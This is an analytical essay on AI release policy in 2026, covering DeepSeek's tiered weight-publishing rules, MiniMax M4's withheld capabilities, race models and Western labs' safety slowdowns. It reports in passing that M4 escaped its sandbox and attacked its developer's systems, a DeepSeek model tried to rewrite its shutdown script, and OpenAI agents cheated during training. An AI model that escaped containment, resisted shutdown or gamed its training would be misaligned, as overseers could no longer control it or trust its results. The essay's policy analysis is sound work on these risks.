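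Filtering is much less promising for cyberattacks. Finding a flaw in a program takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing one, so a developer could not remove all the relevant text without ruining the model's ability to program. A developer could still choose not to train the model further on hacking tasks, but Z.ai did train GLM-5.3 further on them. Leaving out that training would probably have held up better than any refusal after the weights were downloaded, because someone else would have had to do the training. It would also have made the model less useful to defenders.

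### Delaying or withholding the weights

In a staged release, the developer offers the model as an online service first and publishes the weights later. Until the weights are public, the developer can still repair or withdraw the model, outsiders can test it, and defenders can use it on their own systems.

How much delaying the release of weights helps depends on how long testing takes. Moonshot's month-long delay with Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been long enough for an assessment like CAISI's of GLM-5.2, which took three weeks, if CAISI had equivalent access. It would have been too short for one like Concordia AI's of DeepSeek V4 Pro, which took 15 weeks. A delay also achieves little if the developer has promised a publication date and will keep to it whatever the testers find.

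Withholding the weights keeps every system-level safeguard in place, but defenders cannot run the model privately and outside researchers cannot examine it directly. Thieves could still take the weights, and rivals could train their own models on the service's answers. The protection also lasts only until another developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, which would be four months if that developer is four months behind.

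### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 turns some of these choices into company rules. The 12-page public summary covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek counts a model as a manipulation risk if it might persuade or deceive people on a large scale or sway important decision-makers. The behaviours it counts as loss of control include deception, self-copying, seeking power and building or improving AI systems without people (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

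For each risk area, DeepSeek asks what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It answers these questions separately for its online service and for published weights, so a model approved for one may fail for the other. It then assigns a tier by comparing the model with the strongest downloadable model and with leading closed ones. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), it sets the tier for each area separately and not by overall benchmark rank. This is sensible because a mediocre model that was exceptionally good at hacking would still get a high tier for cyberattacks.

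The table shows the tiers, with the conditions for L2 as described by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*.

| Tier | Ability in one risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open model, but below the closed frontier | Red-line analysis; strict safeguards, preferably ones that last after release; tests without server filters; consideration of a staged release; approval by the ethics committee |
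| L3 | Equal to or above the closed frontier | No publication unless a red-line analysis finds a sufficient safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally |

DeepSeek takes its red lines, which mark levels of risk it should not reach, from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) says the five kinds of red line depend on where the model runs, who might cause harm and which abilities would let them do it. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version of the model or remove dangerous capabilities, according to 魏's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026).

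The ethics committee decides whether to release the weights of any model in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and may invite outside experts, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. ChinaTechNews adds that the people who evaluate a model must be independent of those who manage its release. But the committee's members are all employees, and some come from teams that would normally want to ship the product. The committee's main value is that it gives someone at DeepSeek a stated duty to approve or refuse a release.

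DeepSeek's rule about testing without server filters is an advance because it covers every model the company plans to publish. A model tested this way is much closer to what people will download than the online service is. But it still has its trained-in refusals, which an attacker can also remove. A stricter test would use a copy already trained to comply with harmful requests.

OpenAI ran such a test before publishing its open models in 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained a copy to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy did worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it did only slightly better than existing open models. That result contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

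DeepSeek's question about a model's tendencies has the same problem. 刘 reports that the company distinguishes between a model that can deceive but tends not to and one that deceives readily. This distinction is useful for accidents with ordinary agents, but it offers little reassurance about deliberate misuse of an open model, because anyone who has the weights can change the model's tendencies.

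Much of DeepSeek's policy depends on judgement. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on experts and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two reasonable committees could disagree about whether a safety margin is sufficient. DeepSeek also has only to "consider" a staged release, which is a weak requirement. It promises to record how severe and likely each harm is, how uncertain the estimate is, and what the model adds by itself and together with earlier models. Outsiders would learn a lot from those records, but the company has not committed to publishing its full analyses of safety margins. It does promise a statement with every new model that names the risk areas covered, summarises the test results and gives reasons for the release, which would be much more than Z.ai provided for GLM-5.2.

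On 4 December, the day after publication, Guancha (观察者网) noticed that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website. DeepSeek may be revising the text rather than abandoning the policy. But it adopted these rules voluntarily, and outsiders would find it hard to hold the company to a document it no longer displays.

### Can the accepted level rise release by release?

The tiers are relative, so the same model can move to a lower one without becoming any safer. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and a new DeepSeek model scores 60. The new model is in L2, so DeepSeek carries out the extra analysis, the committee approves, and DeepSeek releases the weights. The best open score is now 60. A second model that scores 59 would have been in L2 before the release, but it falls into L1 and needs only the ordinary assessment.

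A model that scored exactly 60 would still be in L2, because that tier includes models that match the yardstick. But the committee could reasonably conclude that the model adds almost nothing to what attackers can already download.

Over a year, the effect can be large. In this invented example, open and closed models both improve by 25 points every six months, which keeps the open ones about seven months behind:

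| Date | Best open model | Best closed model | Tier of a model scoring 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 80 | L3 |
| July | 75 | 105 | L2 |
| Following January | 100 | 130 | L1 |

If DeepSeek could publish a model in January only with a documented safety margin, the same model would need no red-line analysis a year later. A company that stayed seven months behind would never have a model in L3, however dangerous its models became, unless one of them caught up in at least one area. ChinaTechNews reports that one of DeepSeek's models sometimes tried to rewrite its shutdown script. Such a model could still be in L1 for loss of control if a more capable open model already existed in that area.

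A relative standard is reasonable for judging the marginal risk of a single release, but the same argument applies to every later release. The accepted level of risk can therefore keep rising without anyone breaking a rule, and the most permissive developer in the world can raise it for everyone else.

The red lines could stop this because they depend on what a model would enable, not on how it compares with its rivals. In the example, if the red line were at 70, a committee doing its job would refuse to publish the model that scored 75 in July. But if another company published that model, DeepSeek could then treat a model that scored 74 as L1 and publish it without checking it against the red line. The record of cumulative risk might reveal the problem, but the committee would still have to act on it. A simpler fix would be to require a red-line analysis for every model above a fixed level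 of ability, whatever other models are available.

### What MiniMax held back

MiniMax M4 could be the next model to raise the yardstick. 爱范儿's *新王 MiniMax M4 突袭！3T，谁说国模掉队了？* (2026) covered its launch on 3 December, the same day DeepSeek published its policy. In its launch post, MiniMax placed M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open models on most of the tasks it observed. According to Antipov's *Китайская MiniMax создала настолько опасный ИИ, что он атаковал собственных разработчиков* (2026), the company also acknowledged that M4 is considerably behind the most advanced foreign models.

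MiniMax reported that during testing and training, M4 found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source code and broke published encryption schemes that had no publicly known breaks. It also combined vulnerabilities to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's infrastructure, after which the company strengthened its defences. MiniMax said it had restricted some capabilities in the public version and would offer them separately to a limited number of approved research institutions in China (Ma, 2026, *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*).

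MiniMax had not released M4's weights at launch. It plans to release them after internal and outside safety tests, which it hopes to finish within weeks, according to TrustList's *MiniMax M4*, a software directory entry. The entry describes the restricted version as a separate Cyber edition. Thirteen days before the launch, MiniMax had described the cryptographic work of another model that it used only internally, so the company already had some experience withholding a model from release.

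MiniMax's approach combines several of the better measures, namely a staged release, outside testing and a weaker public version. Whether that version stays weak depends on how MiniMax made it. Filters on the company's servers would not come with the download, and if MiniMax instead trained the abilities away, someone may be able to train them back. M4 showed its hacking skills before MiniMax restricted the public version, which suggests that the company had to suppress abilities the model already had. The outside testers should therefore try to recover those abilities before MiniMax publishes the weights, and MiniMax should be prepared to delay the release based on the results.

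M4's size will also provide some protection. Its 2.74 trillion parameters would take up about 1.4 terabytes even if compressed to four bits each, which is 14 times the memory of a computer with 96 gigabytes. Few individuals could run or retrain it at home, but a group could rent enough machines, and commercial hosts will probably offer it cheaply.

Guancha (观察者网) reports that Alibaba and Tencent have also announced steps to reduce, before they publish weights, their advanced models' ability to carry out cyberattacks.

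### When one release is enough

These changes matter more together than separately. Suppose *n* developers can each build a certain dangerous model, and each has a probability *p* of publishing it. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all of them hold back is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so:

chance that at least one publishes = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| Developers able to build it | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.05 | *p* = 0.02 |
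|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 14% | 6% |
| 7 | 52% | 30% | 13% |

If seven developers each independently have a 10% chance of publishing, the chance that at least one does is 52%. If one of the seven were certain not to publish, that chance would fall only to 47%. If all seven halved their own chance of publishing, it would fall to 30%. DeepSeek's policy would therefore achieve much more if other developers adopted similar policies.

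The number of developers able to build an open model with a given dangerous ability also changes over time. At first there are perhaps only one or two, so each company's decision matters a lot. A year later there may be seven, some of them outside China. Early restraint gives defenders more time, even if publication eventually becomes likely.

Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained why good intentions don't solve this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). They considered a group whose members all want the best for the world and can each take some action alone, but estimate its value with some error. Someone acts as soon as the most optimistic member thinks the action worthwhile. The larger the group, the more that member is likely to overestimate the action's value.

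For example, suppose that publishing a model would do 1.28 units of net harm, and that each developer's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 10% chance of concluding that publication would do good. Among seven developers, the most optimistic estimate is on average 1.35 units too favorable, which is enough to make the harmful release look slightly beneficial.

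One remedy is for each developer to demand stronger evidence of benefit because others face the same choice. To keep the overall chance at 10%, each of the seven would have to reduce its own chance to about 1.5%. In the example, that means publishing only if the estimated benefit exceeded about 0.9 units. Bostrom and his co-authors also suggest that group members share what they know, decide together or defer to the group. For AI companies, this could mean exchanging test results before release and agreeing on red lines. DeepSeek's use of a public framework makes such agreement easier, because competitors could adopt it too.

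Shared standards would also make the developers' decisions less independent. If all seven made exactly the same judgement, the chance that any of them published would stay at 10%, however many developers there were. A mistake in the common standard would lead all of them to publish, but that risk seems worth accepting because the first release would do most of the damage.

If any one developer could veto a release, the result would be too much caution. The most pessimistic estimate would decide, blocking some models that would have helped defenders more than attackers. That problem is remote for now, because no developer can stop another from publishing. Companies also have commercial reasons to release, while other people bear most of the harm, so they are probably more likely to publish than honest error alone would make them. A law could hold every Chinese developer to the same standard,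 but it would not bind developers abroad, such as Mistral.

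## Does Chinese competition make Western developers less careful?

Chinese competition probably makes Western developers less willing to slow down for long, but there is little sign that it has made them skip precautions on particular models. American companies face more pressure from one another than from Chinese companies, because the leader's closest rival is usually another American company. Most of the pressure from China would remain even if Chinese developers became as careful as Anthropic.

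### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, described race pressure mathematically. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a certain capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score wins:

score = capability − safety

The winner's AI works safely with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

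Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone. If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the team in second place:

leader's safety = lead in capability ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 and enmity is 0.5. The leader's safety is then 0.6, so there is a 40% chance of disaster. The follower could win only by cutting its own safety below 0.3, and winning that way would be worth slightly less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the follower has no reason to cut its safety that far.

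If the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth almost 0.5 to the follower, compared with 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it would cut corners to win. The leader therefore stays at 0.6. The follower never wins, but its presence makes the leader less careful. If the lead were 0.5 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win.

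The number of teams and what they know also matter. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where enmity is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | With five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These figures show why adding competitors can be dangerous even if none is especially reckless, though the figures are not forecasts. They also show a drawback of the public tests that reveal how close rivals are. The results reassure a leader that is far ahead, but they push one with a narrow lead to take more risks.

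### Does the model fit a follower some months behind?

The model's trade-off between speed and safety is realistic. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the security work that followed the Hugging Face break-in, and estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by monitored runs.

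Hostility towards China is also real. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a halt to AI development partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also opposes it because he thinks that a halt is infeasible, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely.

The idea of a single race with one winner fits less well, because companies release new models every few months and those that come second still find customers, as DeepSeek and Z.ai have. A single decisive race is more plausible if AI starts automating AI research so fast that the first company to get there stays ahead.

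The model also treats capabilities as fixed, but Chinese developers learn partly from American AI systems and research. If the American leader slowed down, some Chinese progress would slow too, so the leader would lose less ground than the model implies. On the other hand, the model may understate the temptation to cut corners, because it assumes that a company that causes a disaster loses everything. People outside the company would bear most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic that a released AI system helped cause.

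The formula is easier to apply to real companies if it uses time:

leader's safety = months of lead ÷ (enmity × months that full precautions take)

The next table assumes an enmity of 1 and treats each rival separately. The rival that produces the lower number determines how careful the leader can be. A five-month lag is near the middle of the AI Security Institute's estimate for Chinese models in cyber, while the one-month gap between American companies is an assumption.

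| Rival | Full precautions take 2 months | 6 months | 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company 1 month behind | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Chinese company 5 months behind | 1 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

A Chinese company five months behind the leader greatly affects precautions that take a year and a half, but not those that take two months. It would put as much pressure on the leader as the American rival does only if the leader thought losing to the Chinese company was five times as bad as losing to the American one. Some people in the American industry and government may well think so, and they have good reason to see China as the main source of pressure.

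### Safety rules with exceptions for rivals

Three leading Western developers have safety rules that take competitors into account. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company may lower its safeguards for a type of dangerous capability if another developer builds or releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause when OpenAI introduced it.

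The requirement to stay more protective than the other developer is easy to meet if that developer has published its weights, because almost any safeguard on a closed service would be stronger than refusals that users can remove with little effort. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as open models improve, because OpenAI could argue that attackers already have what they need.

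Rivals can influence OpenAI's decisions even without the special clause. When the company's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it also considers the risk from other developers' models and the evidence about their safeguards. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but outsiders would notice a formal rule change more easily than a committee becoming more lenient.

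Google DeepMind's exception is looser. Its Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in 2025, recommends some precautions for the whole industry, and the company warns that its own adoption may depend on other developers doing the same.

Anthropic had a similar exception before most Americans had heard of DeepSeek. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, allowed it to consider lowering its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to regulate. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the policy also committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time.

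Anthropic dropped that pause commitment with version 3.0 in February 2026. According to Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Time reported that the company would instead try to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts, and would delay development if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe. Under that rule, a close rival in either China or the United States could remove the duty to delay. The version in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), opens with recommendations for industry-wide safety and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

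OpenAI has arguably had grounds to use its exception since spring 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the overall ability of GPT-5, which had special safeguards. But OpenAI has tightened at least some safeguards since then. GPT-6 Astra refused far more deceptive hacking requests than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and OpenAI extended its monitoring in August. The exceptions could weaken safety in the future, but they are poor evidence that Chinese releases have already weakened it.

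The exceptions would still matter if Chinese developers improved their safety practices. xAI and Mistral also failed the Future of Life Institute's assessment, and a dangerous release by either could give OpenAI the same excuse.

### How American companies reacted to Chinese releases

The clearest public promise to speed up came after DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive, especially for its price, and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model, four days later, but DeepSeek seems to have made little difference to the timing. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had said that outside safety testers had examined o3-mini and that it would launch in about two weeks. DeepSeek may have sped up later OpenAI products.

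The more visible response was to offer more for free. Within days of R1's release, Altman announced that free ChatGPT users would get o3-mini.

OpenAI also began preparing an open-weight release of its own, and in that case competition did not stop it from testing. In July 2025, the month Moonshot released Kimi K2, Altman postponed the launch to allow more safety tests. The models, which OpenAI had tested by training a copy to be as dangerous as possible, came out in early August, about three weeks later than planned.

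Americans have mostly reacted to the much stronger Chinese models of 2026 with accusations and warnings, such as the distillation charge against Moonshot and Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3's safeguards. About a month after Kimi K3 appeared, and two months after GLM-5.2, OpenAI announced that it had slowed its training.

Chinese competition has had a clearer effect on the politics of regulation. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that President Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there. Trump had just agreed with President Xi Jinping to share information on AI dangers. If fear of losing to China keeps American rules weak, it also leaves American companies free to cut corners when competing with one another. Anthropic cited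 the lack of regulation as one reason for dropping its pause commitment, so this indirect effect may matter more than any single Chinese release.

### The slowdowns of 2026

From August to November 2026, the two best-rated companies in the Future of Life Institute's index announced that they were holding back training. Google DeepMind, which came third, is not in the table.

| Announced | Company | What it delayed | Stated reason | Length |
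|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, with the largest planned run still on hold |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Agents' unexpected behaviour on government websites | Until it was confident in additional safeguards |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next frontier model | A higher standard of safety | At least six weeks |

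Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for doing tasks well. OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's August measures went beyond the two-week pause. Right after the break-in, it stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, and reviewed them one by one. It also set a rule that staff should pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alarm is false. A significant number of runs involving Astra were still paused on 18 August because their computing environments did not yet meet the new security requirements.

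The framework is stricter than what OpenAI did with Astra. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company is supposed to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards. OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that level for Astra, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Astra was on sale by 11 September.

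After the September pause, OpenAI built offline training environments and had its strongest models try to break out of them, according to its 23 October post *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The post includes a section on resuming frontier training.

Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier Claude model from November to January. It also reassigned more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as preventing misalignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS, 2026) reports that the company also postponed some product launches.

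Outsiders cannot easily check why a developer has slowed down. The Chinese outlet Yicai reported suspicions that a company could present a disappointing training run as a safety pause. OpenAI was also short of computing power in September and stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). Anthropic could afford to wait, since it announced its delay 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). But the Hugging Face break-in was real, and reassigning staff would be an expensive way for Anthropic to improve its image.

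These decisions are strong evidence against the idea that Chinese competition forces American companies to move as fast as they can. Both companies slowed down while Chinese models were only about four months behind in cyber capabilities. The delays were also shorter than that lead. Six weeks is about a third of four months, and Anthropic would lose that much of its lead only if Chinese developers kept up their pace without learning from its models.

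An American company that took a longer delay alone, of a year or two, would probably fall behind Chinese competitors as well as American ones, because Chinese developers trail by four to eight months. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies used the time for alignment research.

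### Capability, price and safety practice

People often blame "the race with China" without separating what Chinese companies can build, how little they charge and how careful they are. Better safety work by Chinese developers would directly change only the last of these.

| Source of pressure | How it could make American developers less careful | What better Chinese safety practice would change |
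|---|---|---|
| Capability | Developers fear losing the lead if they slow down | Little, except while extra testing delays Chinese releases |
| Price | Lost revenue makes costly safeguards harder to justify | Almost nothing |
| Safety practice | Developers decide that their own restraint is pointless, or relax their rules | A great deal, if other careless developers also improved |

A Chinese model as capable as Mythos 5 would threaten Anthropic's lead even if its developer had tested it thoroughly. Testing could even make the model a stronger commercial rival, because customers who now avoid Chinese models on safety grounds might buy it. Thorough testing by DeepSeek would also do little to reassure people who fear that China's government would misuse powerful AI.

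Chinese developers' low prices put pressure on Western developers' revenue, but they probably have little effect on spending on safeguards. In the AI Security Institute's tests, a long run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about 71 times as much as one with DeepSeek V4 Pro. If monitoring added 20% to the cost of the Claude run, it would cost about 86 times as much, but most customers who choose on price would already have left. The Claude run would go from 1.8 to 2.2 times the cost of one with GLM-5.2, which might lose Anthropic a few more customers. The same 20% could matter much more if an American competitor offered a similar model at a similar price without the monitoring.

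Chinese safety practice most strongly affects Western developers' decisions about misuse. If a Chinese company has just published the weights of a model that can build exploits, an American company could reasonably relax its restrictions on an equally capable model, and the total risk might barely change. Most of the harm in that case comes from the Chinese release, so counting the American company's response as a second large harm would overstate the damage.

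That reasoning does not extend to a company's control over its own agents. A careless release by a Chinese developer does not make it safer for OpenAI to run an agent that breaks out of its sandbox. If an American company loosened its internal controls after a Chinese release, it would be responding to the competitor's speed, not to its handling of misuse.

### How much time does skipping tests save?

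A developer probably saves three to six weeks by skipping pre-release safety testing. OpenAI's additional tests delayed its open models by about three weeks in 2025, and CAISI also took three weeks to assess GLM-5.2. OpenAI released Astra within five weeks of announcing that the model might have reached the Critical level. Concordia's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro took 15 weeks, but a developer can start such work before training ends and doesn't have to wait for every result before releasing a model.

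Companies under pressure can also cut back on testing. The Decoder noted reports in 2025 that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Financial Times wrote that some testers had only days for work that had once taken months. Cutting testing from months to days could save a company far more than six weeks, though newer models come out more often and need less testing if they differ little from their predecessors.

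The time saved by testing less doesn't accumulate from one model to the next. If DeepSeek tested each model for an extra month while training the next one, every release would come a month later, but the delay wouldn't grow with each generation unless the tests took computing power or staff away from training.

A month of extra testing by Chinese developers could therefore increase their lag from five months to six. In the race model with an enmity of 1, the extra month makes no difference if full precautions take two months, because the leader can already take them all. If precautions take six months, the leader's safety rises from 0.83 to 1. If they take 18 months, it rises from 0.28 to 0.33.

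Release schedules would probably respond less than the model predicts. An American company that plans to launch a model in two weeks has little reason to care whether a Chinese equivalent will arrive in five months or six. It would care much more if the Chinese model were due in the same month or were ahead in an important skill such as finding vulnerabilities. At present, the main benefit of an extra month of testing in China is that the developer might find a reason to change or withhold the model.

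### Rivalry among American companies

Much of the evidence for race pressure fits rivalry among American companies better than competition from China. When the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its testing, it named Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors, although DeepSeek's R1 had alarmed investors less than three months earlier. Anthropic's pause commitment ended in February 2026, when even the estimates most favorable to China put Chinese models several months behind, while OpenAI and Google were much closer.

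Revenue supports the same conclusion. When OpenAI slowed its training in August, Yicai cited foreign reports that investors were disappointed by OpenAI's growth compared with that of Anthropic, another American company that sells similar products to the same customers. OpenAI's quarterly revenue had risen by 18% to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue in the same quarter was more than $11.5 billion.

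Chief executives Altman and Amodei have both treated their domestic rivals as an obstacle to slowing down. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with competing companies, though Siddiqui reported that this could be hard to agree on. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He treated global coordination as a separate and probably harder step. Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but China's state-backed Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI as ‘Cold War’*, 2026).

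Competition can also improve safety. Amodei says that when a responsible practice helps Anthropic attract recruits, the companies those recruits turned down often become interested in it too. That pressure is probably weaker between American and Chinese companies, which compete less for the same staff. DeepSeek is also unlikely to shame OpenAI into better testing while DeepSeek's own practice is so much worse.

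The best argument for giving China more weight is that the American government could solve the problem of domestic competition by itself. A law that imposed the same testing on OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would remove much of their incentive to undercut one another. Chinese competition would then be the main reason to limit how strict the law was or how long a slowdown could last. With a lead of several months, American developers could spend six weeks on tests and stay ahead, but the year or more that Amodei wants would lose them that lead unless Chinese developers slowed down too.

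## Could the Chinese state make up for thin company safety work in a crisis?

Competition discourages companies from slowing down, but a government can order them to, and the Chinese government faces fewer obstacles than most. It could probably shut down a dangerous system that was still inside a Chinese company if it found out in time, but it could do very little about a model whose weights people abroad had already downloaded.

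The case for relying on the state rests on how fast it has acted before. In July 2021, four days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. In April 2026 the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese-founded AI start-up, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The state also owns the carriers that run China's international internet links and the companies that run its electricity grid. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) has no doubt that Beijing could stop a company from releasing weights, by legal or other means. On this view, it matters less that Z.ai has no published rules for pausing, because the government could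 impose a pause.

### Which rules are binding?

China has binding rules for AI and official documents about catastrophic risk, but there is little overlap between them.

| Instrument | Binding? | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI rules (2023), with registration and security assessments | Yes, for services offered to the public in China | Political and illegal content |
| Cybersecurity incident reporting rules (2025) | Yes | Attacks, faults and leaks that cause serious damage |
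| Guidelines on AI agents (May 2026) | Official guidelines | Detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents |
| Emergency-response document for generative AI | Technical guidance | Content, with some attention to data, cybersecurity and tampering |
| AI Safety Governance Framework (version 3.0, 2026) | No | A wide range of risks, including loss of control |

The 2023 rules don't apply to a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public, so they wouldn't cover a research model like the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The reporting rules give most companies four hours to report a serious incident, but they don't count a worrying test result as an incident unless it causes damage.

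The Safety Governance Framework comes closest to Western developers' own frameworks. Its second version, from 2025, recommended keeping sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons out of training data and building "circuit breakers" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, were less impressed by its advice on open models, which only called for better assessment of how flaws spread from them. They also found that controlling political content had been the main reason for China's binding AI rules.

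The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on 14 September 2026 under the CAC's guidance (Xinhua, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布*, 2026). In the preface, the committee warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement and might outrun human foresight and control. A new appendix covers the management of agents. But the committee also calls promoting innovation its first priority.

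This guidance may become mandatory. TC260 drafted a plan for technical standards four months after the first framework, and standards for labelling AI-generated content have since taken effect. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng says regulators can hold companies to version 3.0 even though it is not mandatory. But the first requirements to become mandatory have concerned content, which China already regulated heavily.

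### What officials have said about catastrophe

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source and for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Sheehan (2026), in *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, read the line on open source as existing policy and the closing words on preventing "loss of control" as unusually strong. In Chinese policy, however, "loss of control" can also refer to the state losing control of a technology or to an industrial system going wrong.

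*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), published in November in the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, said that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warned that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but the essay did not call for slowing down. It also argued that no single country's controls and emergency measures would be enough, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing could manage a crisis alone.

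Legislation has moved slowly. The government announced plans for an AI law in 2023, and in 2025 Xi asked for new AI laws and risk monitoring, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). In August 2026 a Foreign Ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up its research into broader legislation. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, expects more testing of capabilities before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish. Those two changes would reduce catastrophic risk more than any measure now in force.

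Officials have also discussed keeping the best models in China. In meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in June and early July, the Commerce Ministry brought up limiting overseas access to both closed and open models, though the limits might apply only to future ones. The Straits Times also describes a proposal from a roundtable of Chinese legal experts in May. Under it, developers of basic open-source tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced technology would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay private or within China.

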